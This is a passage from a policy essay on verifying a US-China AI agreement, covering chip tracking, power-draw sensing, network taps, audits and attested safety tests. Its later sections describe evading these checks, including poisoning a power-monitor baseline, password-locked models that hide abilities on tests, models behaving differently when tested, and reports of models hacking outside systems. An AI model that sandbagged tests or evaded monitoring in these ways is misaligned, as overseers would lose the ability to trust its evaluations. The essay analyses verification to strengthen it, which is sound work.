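Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that demonstrated a way to measure and reduce such leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks. This is encouraging for a single check on a single claim, but it doesn't show that a whole system of checks, repeated for years, would withstand a national intelligence service that can combine the results with its other intelligence. No safeguard in the agreement can limit what that service works out from other sources.

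Optimists reply that new tools can already prove more while revealing less. Confidential computing lets a chip process data that even the computer's owner can't read. It is available on Nvidia's H100 and later chips, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says it can support credible claims about less sensitive computations on a limited scale. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a trial of model tests inside cryptographically secure environments. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify large-scale AI development confidentially, because their six layers of verification are largely independent and no single one has to be perfect. An essay in Lawfare calls verification possible but not trivial.

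The optimists' case is stronger for narrow claims than for broad ones. A lab could probably prove that a test ran on a given model before a given date without revealing the questions or the weights. Proving that its testers tried hard to make the model misbehave would be much harder, because an inspector would want to see what they tried, and a list of successful attacks is useful to anyone who wants to misuse the model.

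Another option is to let a neutral body see the secrets and report only whether each side is complying. This avoids the problem in principle, but both governments have to believe that the body is impartial and free of the other side's spies, which is a lot to ask after Iraq. Even the strongest supporters of an agreement expect some leaks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists the exposure of sensitive information among its own drawbacks, and a related draft, *Article IX* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, promises only to keep as much of that information confidential as possible.

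Daley wants American and Chinese specialists to start testing such systems now, to find out what they detect, what they leak and how quickly they give warning. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent when it began work on detecting nuclear tests in 1976, although a complete ban was not close. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War tried out methods together for two decades, and many of these became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. AI moves too fast for a 20-year study, so Daley proposes short rounds of tests that each country could begin separately. The tests wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable, but they would make it harder for opponents to invent a new technical objection every time the two governments came close to a deal.

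## Verifying chips, data centres and training runs

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement start with compute. Anyone can copy an algorithm or training data onto a disk, but the chips for a frontier training run fill a large building, cost hundreds of millions of dollars and use as much power as a town. Harack and colleagues argue that chips, as physical objects, are easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms.

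Very few companies can make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of them, that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory they need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore follow most new chips from production to the data centre. They would also need access to whoever makes Huawei's chips, which sell in the hundreds of thousands.

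Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and think researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

### A secret run of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose a company breaks an agreement by carrying out an undeclared training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size above which California's AI law applies. If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 manages in practice, the run takes

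10²⁶ ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds.

The power figures below use Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts.

| Chips | Time needed | Power | Would a satellite show the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 8 years | 1 megawatt | Probably not |
| 10,000 | About 290 days | 10 megawatts | Borderline |
| 100,000 | About 29 days | 100 megawatts | Very likely, unless the builders went to great lengths to hide it |

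The company would probably choose one of the larger sites, since a model that took eight years to train would be obsolete by the time it was finished. It would have a fair chance of hiding a building with 10,000 chips, but it would have to keep the training run secret for most of a year. With 100,000 chips the run would take only a month, but analysts would probably have spotted a site ten times larger during construction.

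A Chinese company using Huawei's less efficient chips would find it harder to hide a cluster equivalent to 10,000 H100s, because the cluster would draw about 25 megawatts.

The company might do better to hide the run in a data centre that everyone knows about. Colossus 2, with the capacity of about 1.1 million H100s, could finish it in less than three days, and satellite images wouldn't show what the chips were computing. Verifiers therefore have to find hidden chips and establish what the known ones are computing.

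### What a state can check from outside

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods by the access they require. A state can use some from outside the inspected country, others require that country's permission, and the rest depend on rules about the chips.

Satellites are the most developed of the outside methods. They work well on large sites because the cooling equipment stands out. A data centre with 10,000 H100s normally has cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which is very unusual for a building of its size. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

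Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts. Their estimate rests largely on one program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. An intelligence service with better images might do better, but a state that hid its cooling or built underground would make the search much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state could hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding one at the upper end of that range would be difficult.

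Electricity records can reveal a site that satellites miss, because AI chips draw a lot of power day and night. But so do other industries, such as cryptocurrency mining. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at between 335 and 1,325 above 10 megawatts, which is few enough to investigate, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A foreign government would also need the power company's records, which it might have to steal.

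Governments already use customs and financial records against smuggling and money laundering, and could use them to look for hidden chips. But a secret training run on 10,000 chips would need only 1% of the roughly one million unaccounted for, and a domestic factory could supply that many without creating a customs record.

### Declarations and inspections

Declarations and inspections require permission but very little new technology. Each country declares its data centres and the chips inside them. Inspectors then visit, count the chips, check their serial numbers against the declaration, and install seals and cameras to detect any removal of chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency has used seals on nuclear material for decades, and the New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each per year.

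Inspectors can also visit chip factories. A factory's size and number of lithography machines limit how many chips it can make, so inspectors could notice if its declared output was implausibly low.

Scher and Thiergart make the strongest case for this approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They think most of the technical methods need years of research, but that physical access can often replace them. If chips can't yet report their location reliably, for example, inspectors can count them and leave cameras behind. If nobody can tell what some of the chips are doing, inspectors can demand that those chips be switched off and check that they stay off, as some of the stricter proposals would require.

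On-site inspection is the best answer to the objection that verification isn't ready, but it replaces an engineering problem with a political one, because visits also expose secrets. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments strongly want an agreement. Otherwise, few would let a rival's inspectors stay in their main data centres.

Counting chips doesn't show what they computed, so Scher and Thiergart also discuss "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of every job the chips have run, inspectors check its accuracy, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. The largest sites are the easiest to find, but they must account for the largest share of their chip-hours. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 69 million chip-hours, so to rule out one such run over a year, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would have to account for more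 than 92% of its chip-hours, and Colossus 2 for more than 99.2%.

To check the register, inspectors pick some of the declared jobs and run them again on computers that both sides trust. They don't need to repeat many. If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check k of them at random, they catch at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding one, however many records there are. But AI computations don't always give exactly the same result twice, so inspectors have to allow some mismatch, and a cheat could try to hide false records within that allowance. The method also needs a mutually trusted data centre, which rival governments would have to build and guard together.

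### Devices in the chips

Some AI chips already support attestation, in which hardware or software produces a signed record that a stated computation took place or that a machine is in a stated condition. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that outsiders can verify that chips in a data centre are genuine Nvidia products with the latest security updates. With confidential computing, they can also verify which code is running in a protected part of the chip.

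A customer who trusts Nvidia may find this convincing, but the Chinese government has much less reason to. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Each side would have to worry that the other had tampered with the design, or had extracted the secret key a chip uses to sign its records and could forge them.

Chips could also report their location. A server at a known place sends a coded question to a chip and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow reply shows very little about the distance, since the network may have been busy.

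*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as highly effective and much less invasive than an inspection, but lists it as novel, meaning nobody uses it yet to enforce export controls. The paper describes export controls as a good place to test methods that AI agreements could use later.

A trial of location tracking for chips may be close. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, found that timed signals backed by physical inspections would be the most practical way to locate chips and would help catch smugglers at a reasonable cost. It also warned that the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some way of tracking the location of advanced American chips. Nvidia's trade association called the bill's demands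 "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But one of its sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November, senators were considering adding the Act and two other chip security bills to the annual defence bill.

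If the act passes, it will test the tracking technology, but not its use between rivals who have agreed to it. Chinese buyers who don't want the American government to know where their chips are would have good reason to disable the tracking. Under an agreement, both countries would have to install it, and China would presumably want Huawei's chips to respond to a server that it trusted.

### Devices beside the chips

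Devices outside the chips avoid some of these problems, because engineers can add them to existing data centres and each side can build its own. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a network tap, a device that sits on every cable connecting a data centre to the outside world. It works as follows:

1. The tap makes a cryptographic fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves, and sends only the fingerprints to the inspectors.
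2. The operator stores the data itself.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some fingerprints at random, and the operator enters the matching data into a secure facility.
4. Computers there check whether the declared jobs explain the data, and tell the inspectors only the result.

A simple optical splitter copies the signal, so the operator can watch everything the tap sends, which limits what a dishonest inspector could steal. The tap makes it much harder to get a secretly trained model out of the building unnoticed, though it doesn't directly prevent the training run. Guards would still have to make sure that nobody added another cable or walked out with a disk.

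So far this is a design, and its inventors expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* fits such taps into a complete system that should cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Scher and Thiergart like a simpler device that would limit the flow of data between groups of chips. The chips could still send text to customers but couldn't efficiently share the much larger amounts of data needed to train one model together.

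### Reading the power supply

A sensor on a chip's power supply can help show whether the chip is training a model. During training, the chip repeatedly processes data and then updates the model's weights, and the update leaves a distinctive pattern in its electric current. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. A program trained on the recordings could distinguish training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data.

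They then tried to fool it by disguising training in four ways. They tested each disguise on a version of the program that had seen the other three. For three of the disguises, it caught at least 99% of the recordings. It caught only 48–88% for the fourth, which mixed a light form of training with ordinary use, but adding a rule to detect the update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, so a cheat would need more chips or more time.

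In November, Kimpson (2026) took the opposite approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The inspector records the current while the chip does only permitted work, then treats any departure from that pattern as suspicious, so there is no need to guess how a cheat might disguise training. In tests on one H200, the system caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, usually within about three seconds.

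But the system depends on the operator running only permitted work during the first recording. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording, the system can learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm when it happens later. In one test, adding 18 five-second samples of training to 340 samples of permitted work was enough to hide one kind of secret training completely.

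False alarms are also a problem at scale. The system raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which is excellent for one chip, but at the same rate a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce over 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could require a longer suspicious pattern before reacting, since a real training run lasts for days or weeks, but nobody has shown how well that works in a full data centre. Kimpson's test model also had only 168 million parameters, while frontier models are thousands of times larger.

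These tests ask what kind of work a chip is doing. A power meter is much worse at measuring how much work it does, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found with Nvidia's older A100 chips. The energy used per operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. A cheat can therefore do the declared work cheaply and spend the energy saved on secret work. In the worst case, the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work can use a faster number format.)

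The limit fell sharply, to 5.9%, when the inspectors could rerun the declared work under the same conditions and the operator accepted the strictest other restrictions. But if the same figure applied to a very large site such as Colossus 2, a year of readings still couldn't rule out eight secret runs of 10²⁶ operations.

### Six layers

No single method is reliable enough yet, so Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. They considered large projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and assumed that a government was trying to cheat.

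| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The fullest view of what a chip does | Each side may distrust the other's suppliers, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Engineers can add some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-running | Also works with existing chips | Needs trusted computers to check the results |
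| Whistleblower programmes | Need little preparation | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews with staff | Need little preparation | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | A state can act alone | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

In principle, each layer could verify an agreement by itself if fully developed, but together they compensate for one another's weaknesses. If someone tampers with a chip so that it falsely reports being idle, a power meter can show that it is working. If an operator finds a way to falsify the meter's readings, the engineers who set this up may talk about it, and an inspector who hears a rumour can ask for the network tap's data from the relevant week.

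Even unreliable layers can discourage cheating. If each of the six had only a 30% chance of catching a violation, and the chances were independent, a cheat would face an 88% chance of being caught. The three layers that rely on people would give a 66% chance. But these three are probably not fully independent, because a violation that needs only a few trusted people is harder for whistleblowers, interviewers and spies to discover.

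Baker and colleagues think the layers based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. They expect states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't faced a serious attempt to defeat them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after reviewing 20 hardware methods. The most practical methods mainly help with monitoring or paperwork. Those that treaties need most, including meters inside chips and proofs of training, are still in research and development. A proof of training would show that a model came from the training run its developer declared. Some of these proofs might eventually be zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else.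 Cankaya's system keeps them as an option for when the technology matures.

### Which agreements could states verify now?

In a 2025 study for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues considered which agreements states could verify immediately and which they could verify after five years of serious work.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable now? | After five years of work? |
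|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

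States could verify the first three kinds of agreement with existing hardware, because these agreements resemble older deals on nuclear energy and other sensitive technology. The political limits concern trust, since a country that gives away chips or knowledge has to accept some risk that the recipient will misuse them. A ban on our secret training run would be a rule about what data centres compute, and such rules were unverifiable in 2025, according to the study.

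The study suggests two ways to change this. One uses the confidential computing that some chips already offer, and the other uses new devices on the network. In both, the operator produces fingerprints of its data and later proves in a neutral data centre that the work followed the rules. Both would need inspectors to check and monitor the hardware. Harack and colleagues think developers might build and install the network devices after only several months of concentrated work, while new features inside chips would take several years.

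That timetable looks optimistic. The 2026 tests of chips' electric current were promising but used only one chip at a time, and the network tap was still a specification a year after the study came out. But the study said its forecasts depended on governments wanting to build these systems, and neither the United States nor China has made much effort to do so. The slow progress is therefore weak evidence about how hard the engineering is.

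### Better algorithms, split runs and later training

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a cheat needs. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given quality falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after two years a company could match our secret model with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. This would take 1,000 chips about 320 days and draw about one megawatt, well below what satellites can reliably detect.

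Governments could respond by lowering the legal limit on training, but they would then have to monitor many more buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as the limit falls. Inspectors can monitor known chips equally well under a low or a high limit. An agreement might also slow algorithmic progress, especially if it restricted research, but research needs far less equipment than training and is harder to monitor.

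A company could also split a training run across many small sites connected by the internet. Rahman concludes that a well-funded developer could exceed every current and proposed limit this way without using any site large enough to require registration. This costs much more than ordinary training and is still partly theoretical. The largest published run of the kind Rahman studied used about 1/200 as much compute as our secret run, and Rahman says estimates above 10²⁶ operations are very uncertain.

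Such a run would need more chips in total because it is less efficient. That supports Scher and Thiergart's advice to track chips rather than look for secret data centres, since small sites are easy to hide but their owners still have to acquire the chips. Rahman recommends combining a chip register with whistleblower programmes, surprise inspections and ordinary intelligence work. Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed that split training would work well, and still thought states could eventually verify rules on data centres if they monitored small ones too.

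Abilities that a model gains after its main training run are probably the hardest problem of the three. A lab can train a finished model further on a particular skill, or let it spend longer on each question. It can also skip the main run by starting from an open-weight or stolen model. One proposed agreement would limit further training to 10²³ operations, but 1,000 chips could reach that in about three days.

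Running a finished model takes even less equipment than training one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that inspectors would have to monitor almost every relevant group of chips to be confident that nobody was using a model for forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may need to focus on these later stages instead of the main training run.

### How much, but not how carefully

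Even perfect accounts of compute would reveal little about safety practice. Cankaya argues that the total number of operations used to train a model reveals little about whether its developer followed rules such as getting approval before using it internally. Cankaya therefore proposes that inspectors collect fingerprints of each computing job, so that they could later look for almost any kind of violation.

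Suppose the invented companies Pellam and Tarrow each declare a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations and carry it out on 100,000 chips in 58 days. Every chip is where it should be, the power readings look right, and inspectors get the expected results when they repeat some of the work. Both companies pass, but only Tarrow then tests its model before its staff use it. Pellam's engineers start using theirs the same afternoon.

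## Verifying safety practices inside a lab

A foreign government could check a lab's claim that names the model version, the test, the date and the result, but not a promise to "test our models thoroughly", which almost any amount of testing would satisfy. Baker and colleagues suggest writing safety rules as measurable properties of models, data and code. For example, a rule on regular testing could require a new test after every set amount of further training. The table shows four common promises rewritten this way, with invented numbers.

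| Promise | A version that inspectors can check | How they would check it |
|---|---|---|
| We test our models | This version solved fewer than 80 of 400 agreed hacking tasks before any employee used it | A signed test result and a record of first use |
| We contain them | No machine used for tests in March could reach the internet | Network records, and trying to connect from the machines |
| We monitor them | Someone reviewed every serious alert within 24 hours, including alerts about staff | Alert records, and a few alerts that the inspectors trigger |
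| We can stop them | The lab can halt any training run within five minutes | An unannounced drill |

A drill is quick to run and hard to fake. OpenAI's statement that it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds is already nearly checkable, and inspectors could settle it in an afternoon by timing a drill.

Containment is harder to verify than whether a test took place, because logs can't fully show that a model never had a way out. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic could have signed the claim about its test machines in good faith, because it didn't know that some of them had an internet connection. Inspectors would have learned more by trying to open a web page on the machines.

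### Outside auditors

Managed access would let auditors check these claims without giving them unrestricted access to the lab. At Tarrow, the two governments would first agree on the claims and approve the auditors. The auditors would pick ten model versions at random from the lab's register and read each test log on the lab's own screens, with descriptions of successful attacks blacked out. If they asked for something too sensitive, Tarrow would have to answer their question another way. They would report only which claims they had verified.

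Tarrow would reveal its list of models and much about how it runs its tests. The other government would have to trust the auditors and would need chip monitoring or other evidence that the list was complete.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows inspections at short notice. The inspected state may cover equipment and log off its computers, but it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern by other means. No member asked for one of these inspections in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the rules would work in a real dispute.

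### The White House accord

The leading American AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors, though not for the benefit of foreigners. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, for xAI.

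The accord has four layers, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into outside systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
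- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though it mentions that laws might follow one day. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

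The board committee may be the most useful part. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives might have dismissed another internal team too, but they would find it harder to ignore an auditor who reported to the board.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a board committee meeting. Auditors still have no deadline for completing any of their work.

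Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two labs could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. One auditor might agree to look at very little, or check controls it had helped design. Desai runs a company that sells this kind of audit and would gain from stricter standards, but the criticism is fair. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), another professional auditor worries that careless auditors will undercut those who do the work properly, which would give auditors the same temptation to cut corners that labs have.

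Anthropic has announced a more ambitious plan to let evaluators from the consultancy Accenture watch models during training and speak directly to employees, according to *Accenture as an AI referee?* (claudenews, 2026), a blog post about an Engadget report. The two companies reportedly intend to spend at least $1 billion over five years. As of September, nobody had settled what the evaluators could see, whom they would report to or whether they could stop anything.

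### Would such audits reassure Beijing?

Zuckerberg said the purpose of the accord was to give "the American people and our customers confidence", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). That stated purpose doesn't include reassuring foreign governments, and the accord doesn't give them the auditors' reports.

Even if Beijing received every report, a clean one might be only weak evidence that a lab was careful. Suppose 95% of careful labs get a clean report. If each lab chooses its auditor and decides what the auditor may examine, perhaps 70% of careless labs get one too. An official in Beijing who thought an American lab had a 50% chance of being careful should then raise that estimate only to 58%. If the two governments chose the auditor together and only 15% of careless labs passed, a clean report would raise the estimate to 86%.

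Beijing also has reason to doubt that the arrangement is neutral. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force that agreed the December dates with the companies, is a leading figure in the US government's effort to make American labs safe. He is also the director of national intelligence, which puts him in charge of spying on Chinese labs.

One way around this would be to let foreign officials inspect the auditors instead of the labs. The United States and China have done something similar with company accounts. For years China refused to let American regulators inspect the auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong who checked Chinese companies listed in New York. China agreed in 2022, when those companies faced expulsion from American stock exchanges. American inspectors went to Hong Kong and found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they reviewed. The arrangement continued after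 these findings, but it depended on a threat that neither country can make about AI safety. Company accounts are also much less sensitive than a frontier lab's test logs.

China's nearest counterpart to the accord is a set of voluntary commitments that 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed in December 2024 through a government-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams and to test their models by attacking them. The commitments don't provide for independent audits or board oversight. Chinese regulators do have legal powers that the accord lacks, including the power to require security assessments for public AI services. But the US government can't see these assessments, and is unlikely to regard the Cyberspace Administration as an independent auditor.

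Americans could trust a Chinese audit system only if the Chinese government could not easily punish its auditors for an unwelcome finding. The audits would also have to include models that a lab uses only internally, which China's rules for public services mostly do not cover.

### Testing by two governments together

Governments could test the models themselves instead of relying on a private auditor. Two government institutes would agree on a set of tests, run them separately on the same version of a model and compare the results before publishing anything. The developer would have to give both institutes access to the unreleased model, perhaps without its usual filters. Each institute would show the other its questions. Both governments would have to trust the developer to supply the right version, and trust each other not to pass what they learned to their own companies or spies.

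Friendly governments have already tested AI models together. In November 2024 a network of AI safety institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could affect the scores. The network includes the institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore, but China isn't a member. The American and British institutes have since tested several models jointly, including Kimi K3.

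Rivals can share some safety tests more easily than others. A good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains information about building one. A hacking test reveals which attacks a government considers important, and the rivals' intelligence services hack each other. Tests of whether a model stays in the computing environment it is confined to, or accepts an order to stop, would be much easier to share because neither side gains a weapon from them.

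American practice is becoming less open to other governments. The White House's August 2026 plan for testing models before release includes a classified threshold, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), so a foreign government couldn't tell whether an American model had crossed it.

### Interviews and protected reporting

Some breaches use few chips but involve many people. For example, Pellam's engineers could use an untested model for five weeks on only a handful of servers, but dozens of them would know about it.

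Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could reach a lab's employees. The lab privately shows employees some of the claims it has made to the inspectors. Employees then meet the inspectors regularly in person and answer questions from an agreed list. Between meetings, they can report a false claim anonymously, perhaps for a reward. Regular meetings that everyone has to attend matter because an employer could otherwise identify and intimidate anyone who asked to talk.

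If 40 engineers knew about the early use, and each independently had a 5% chance of mentioning it, the inspectors would have an 87% chance of hearing about it. If only three knew, the chance would be 14%. The chance would be zero for Pellam's open internet connection, because nobody had noticed it.

Interviews could reveal anything a lab's staff know, so the questions have to stay narrow. Inspectors also have to trust that the home government will protect people who speak. That is a large assumption in China, where a court might treat test results as state secrets, and not a trivial one in the United States. Regulators in many industries use interviews and whistleblower programmes, but the United States and China have never tried them on each other's AI labs.

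The number of human witnesses may also fall, because AI now does a growing part of the work of developing models. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues suggest that labs could be required to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone at the lab could remove that training, but that person would then be a human witness.

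### One attested test from start to finish

Attestation could replace some of this trust in people with trust in machines. Here is how Tarrow might prove the claim about 400 hacking tasks:

1. Tarrow finishes training a model on 2 March. It computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that would change completely if a single weight changed, and deposits it with a joint office. It then copies the weights, in encrypted form, to a secured machine.
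2. The inspectors send the machine 400 encrypted tasks that Tarrow has never seen. Both sides have already read the program that will run the tasks and mark the answers.
3. The machine's chips sign a statement that they are genuine and are running this program. Only then do the two sides release the keys that decrypt the weights and the tasks.
4. The program checks that the weights match the deposited fingerprint and runs the test. The model solves 61 tasks, below the limit of 80.
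5. The machine signs a certificate and erases everything else.
6. On 9 March Tarrow's staff start using the model.

Tarrow never sees the tasks. The program lets the inspectors run the model but not read any of its weights, and it gives them only the certificate, which keeps them from using their questions to extract secrets.

| Entry on the certificate | The trick it prevents |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the weights | Testing one model and using another |
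| Fingerprint of the tasks | Substituting an easier test |
| Fingerprint of the program | Marking the answers too kindly |
| Date | Testing the model after staff have started using it |
| Number of attempts so far | Repeating the test until the model passes |
| "Pass" | |

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a model that should fail will pass by luck. A model that can solve 22% of such tasks should fail, but about 15% of the time it would score below 80 out of 400 by luck and pass. With five independent attempts, it would pass at least once 56% of the time.

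Because the certificate doesn't show which model Tarrow's staff are using, every server that runs a model has to sign a statement giving the fingerprint of the weights it has loaded. The inspectors compare these fingerprints with the one on the certificate. As a second check, they can rerun a random sample of recorded questions on the tested weights and compare the answers with the recorded ones.

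Tarrow could still cheat by keeping a few servers out of the system. If it has 10,000 servers and runs an untested model on 200 of them, inspectors who examine 200 at random have about a 98% chance of finding at least one. If it uses only ten, the chance falls to 18%. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe are meant for much larger projects than a team of engineers trying out a new model, so interviews are a better way to catch this kind of cheating.

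Fingerprint matching can also be too strict. Companies often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, and the compressed version has a different fingerprint even though it behaves almost identically. An agreement would have to specify which changes require a new test. It would also have to cover changes that don't affect the fingerprint, because the same weights can do much more when connected to better tools.

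These tests are reliable only if the chips keep their signing keys secret. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security chip in 2020, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the technology the tests rely on. Baker and colleagues therefore also consider running the tests on separate machines that the inspectors supply and guard, inside a building whose exits the lab controls. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose could serve the same purpose.

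The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot of private safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. Like the double-blind trial of August 2026, the pilot was a useful test of the procedure, but the participants wanted it to succeed. Nobody has yet tried the procedure with a lab determined to cheat, or between governments that distrust each other's chips.

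### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could establish the same test result without a trusted chip. Tarrow would again deposit a fingerprint of the weights, then run the test on its own computers. Software would turn the calculations into a long set of equations and produce a short proof that they all hold. Anyone with the proof could confirm that the weights with that fingerprint gave passing answers. They would learn nothing else about the weights, and would have to trust only the mathematics and the software that checks the proof.

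The obstacle is the computing time these proofs take. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues at the University of Waterloo built a system that could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At that speed, a test of 400 questions that needed one run each would take up to 100 hours. A hacking task can need hundreds or thousands of runs, and frontier models are far larger. Inspectors could ask for proofs of only a few randomly chosen steps, which would catch large-scale cheating in a fraction of the time.

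Another drawback would remain even with faster software. Tarrow has to run the test itself, so it sees the questions. It can't train the tested model on them, because it has already deposited that model's fingerprint, but it could train its next model on them. The inspectors would need new questions for every test, and good questions about dangerous abilities take a long time to write. A secured machine can keep the questions secret, so the inspectors could reuse them.

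Neither technique reveals much about how a lab's staff behave. A proof can establish how a set of weights responds to a set of questions, but not whether anyone read the alerts or whether a manager who saw a bad result would have stopped the release.

### A model can pass and still be dangerous

The deepest problem is that nobody knows how to test a model well enough to show that it is safe, so even a genuine certificate could not establish this. Suppose a model does nothing dangerous in 3,000 test sessions. One can then be 95% confident that it misbehaves in no more than about one session in 1,000. At that rate, ten million sessions of real use could still include about 10,000 dangerous ones. The calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

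A lab could exploit this. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues showed in 2024 that a developer can train a model to hide an ability unless the user types a password. Such a model would get a genuine certificate with the right fingerprint but a score far too low. In the same experiments, a little further training on good examples often brought the hidden ability back. Inspectors should therefore have the right to train a copy of the model inside the secured machine before they test it.

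Tests also go out of date. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Desai welcomes a new audit for AI agents that includes fresh tests every quarter, but a lab may replace its best model within that time. A treaty that listed particular tests would go out of date even faster, since two governments would have to agree on every change. The governments could instead let a joint technical body replace tests, and make certificates expire after a few months.

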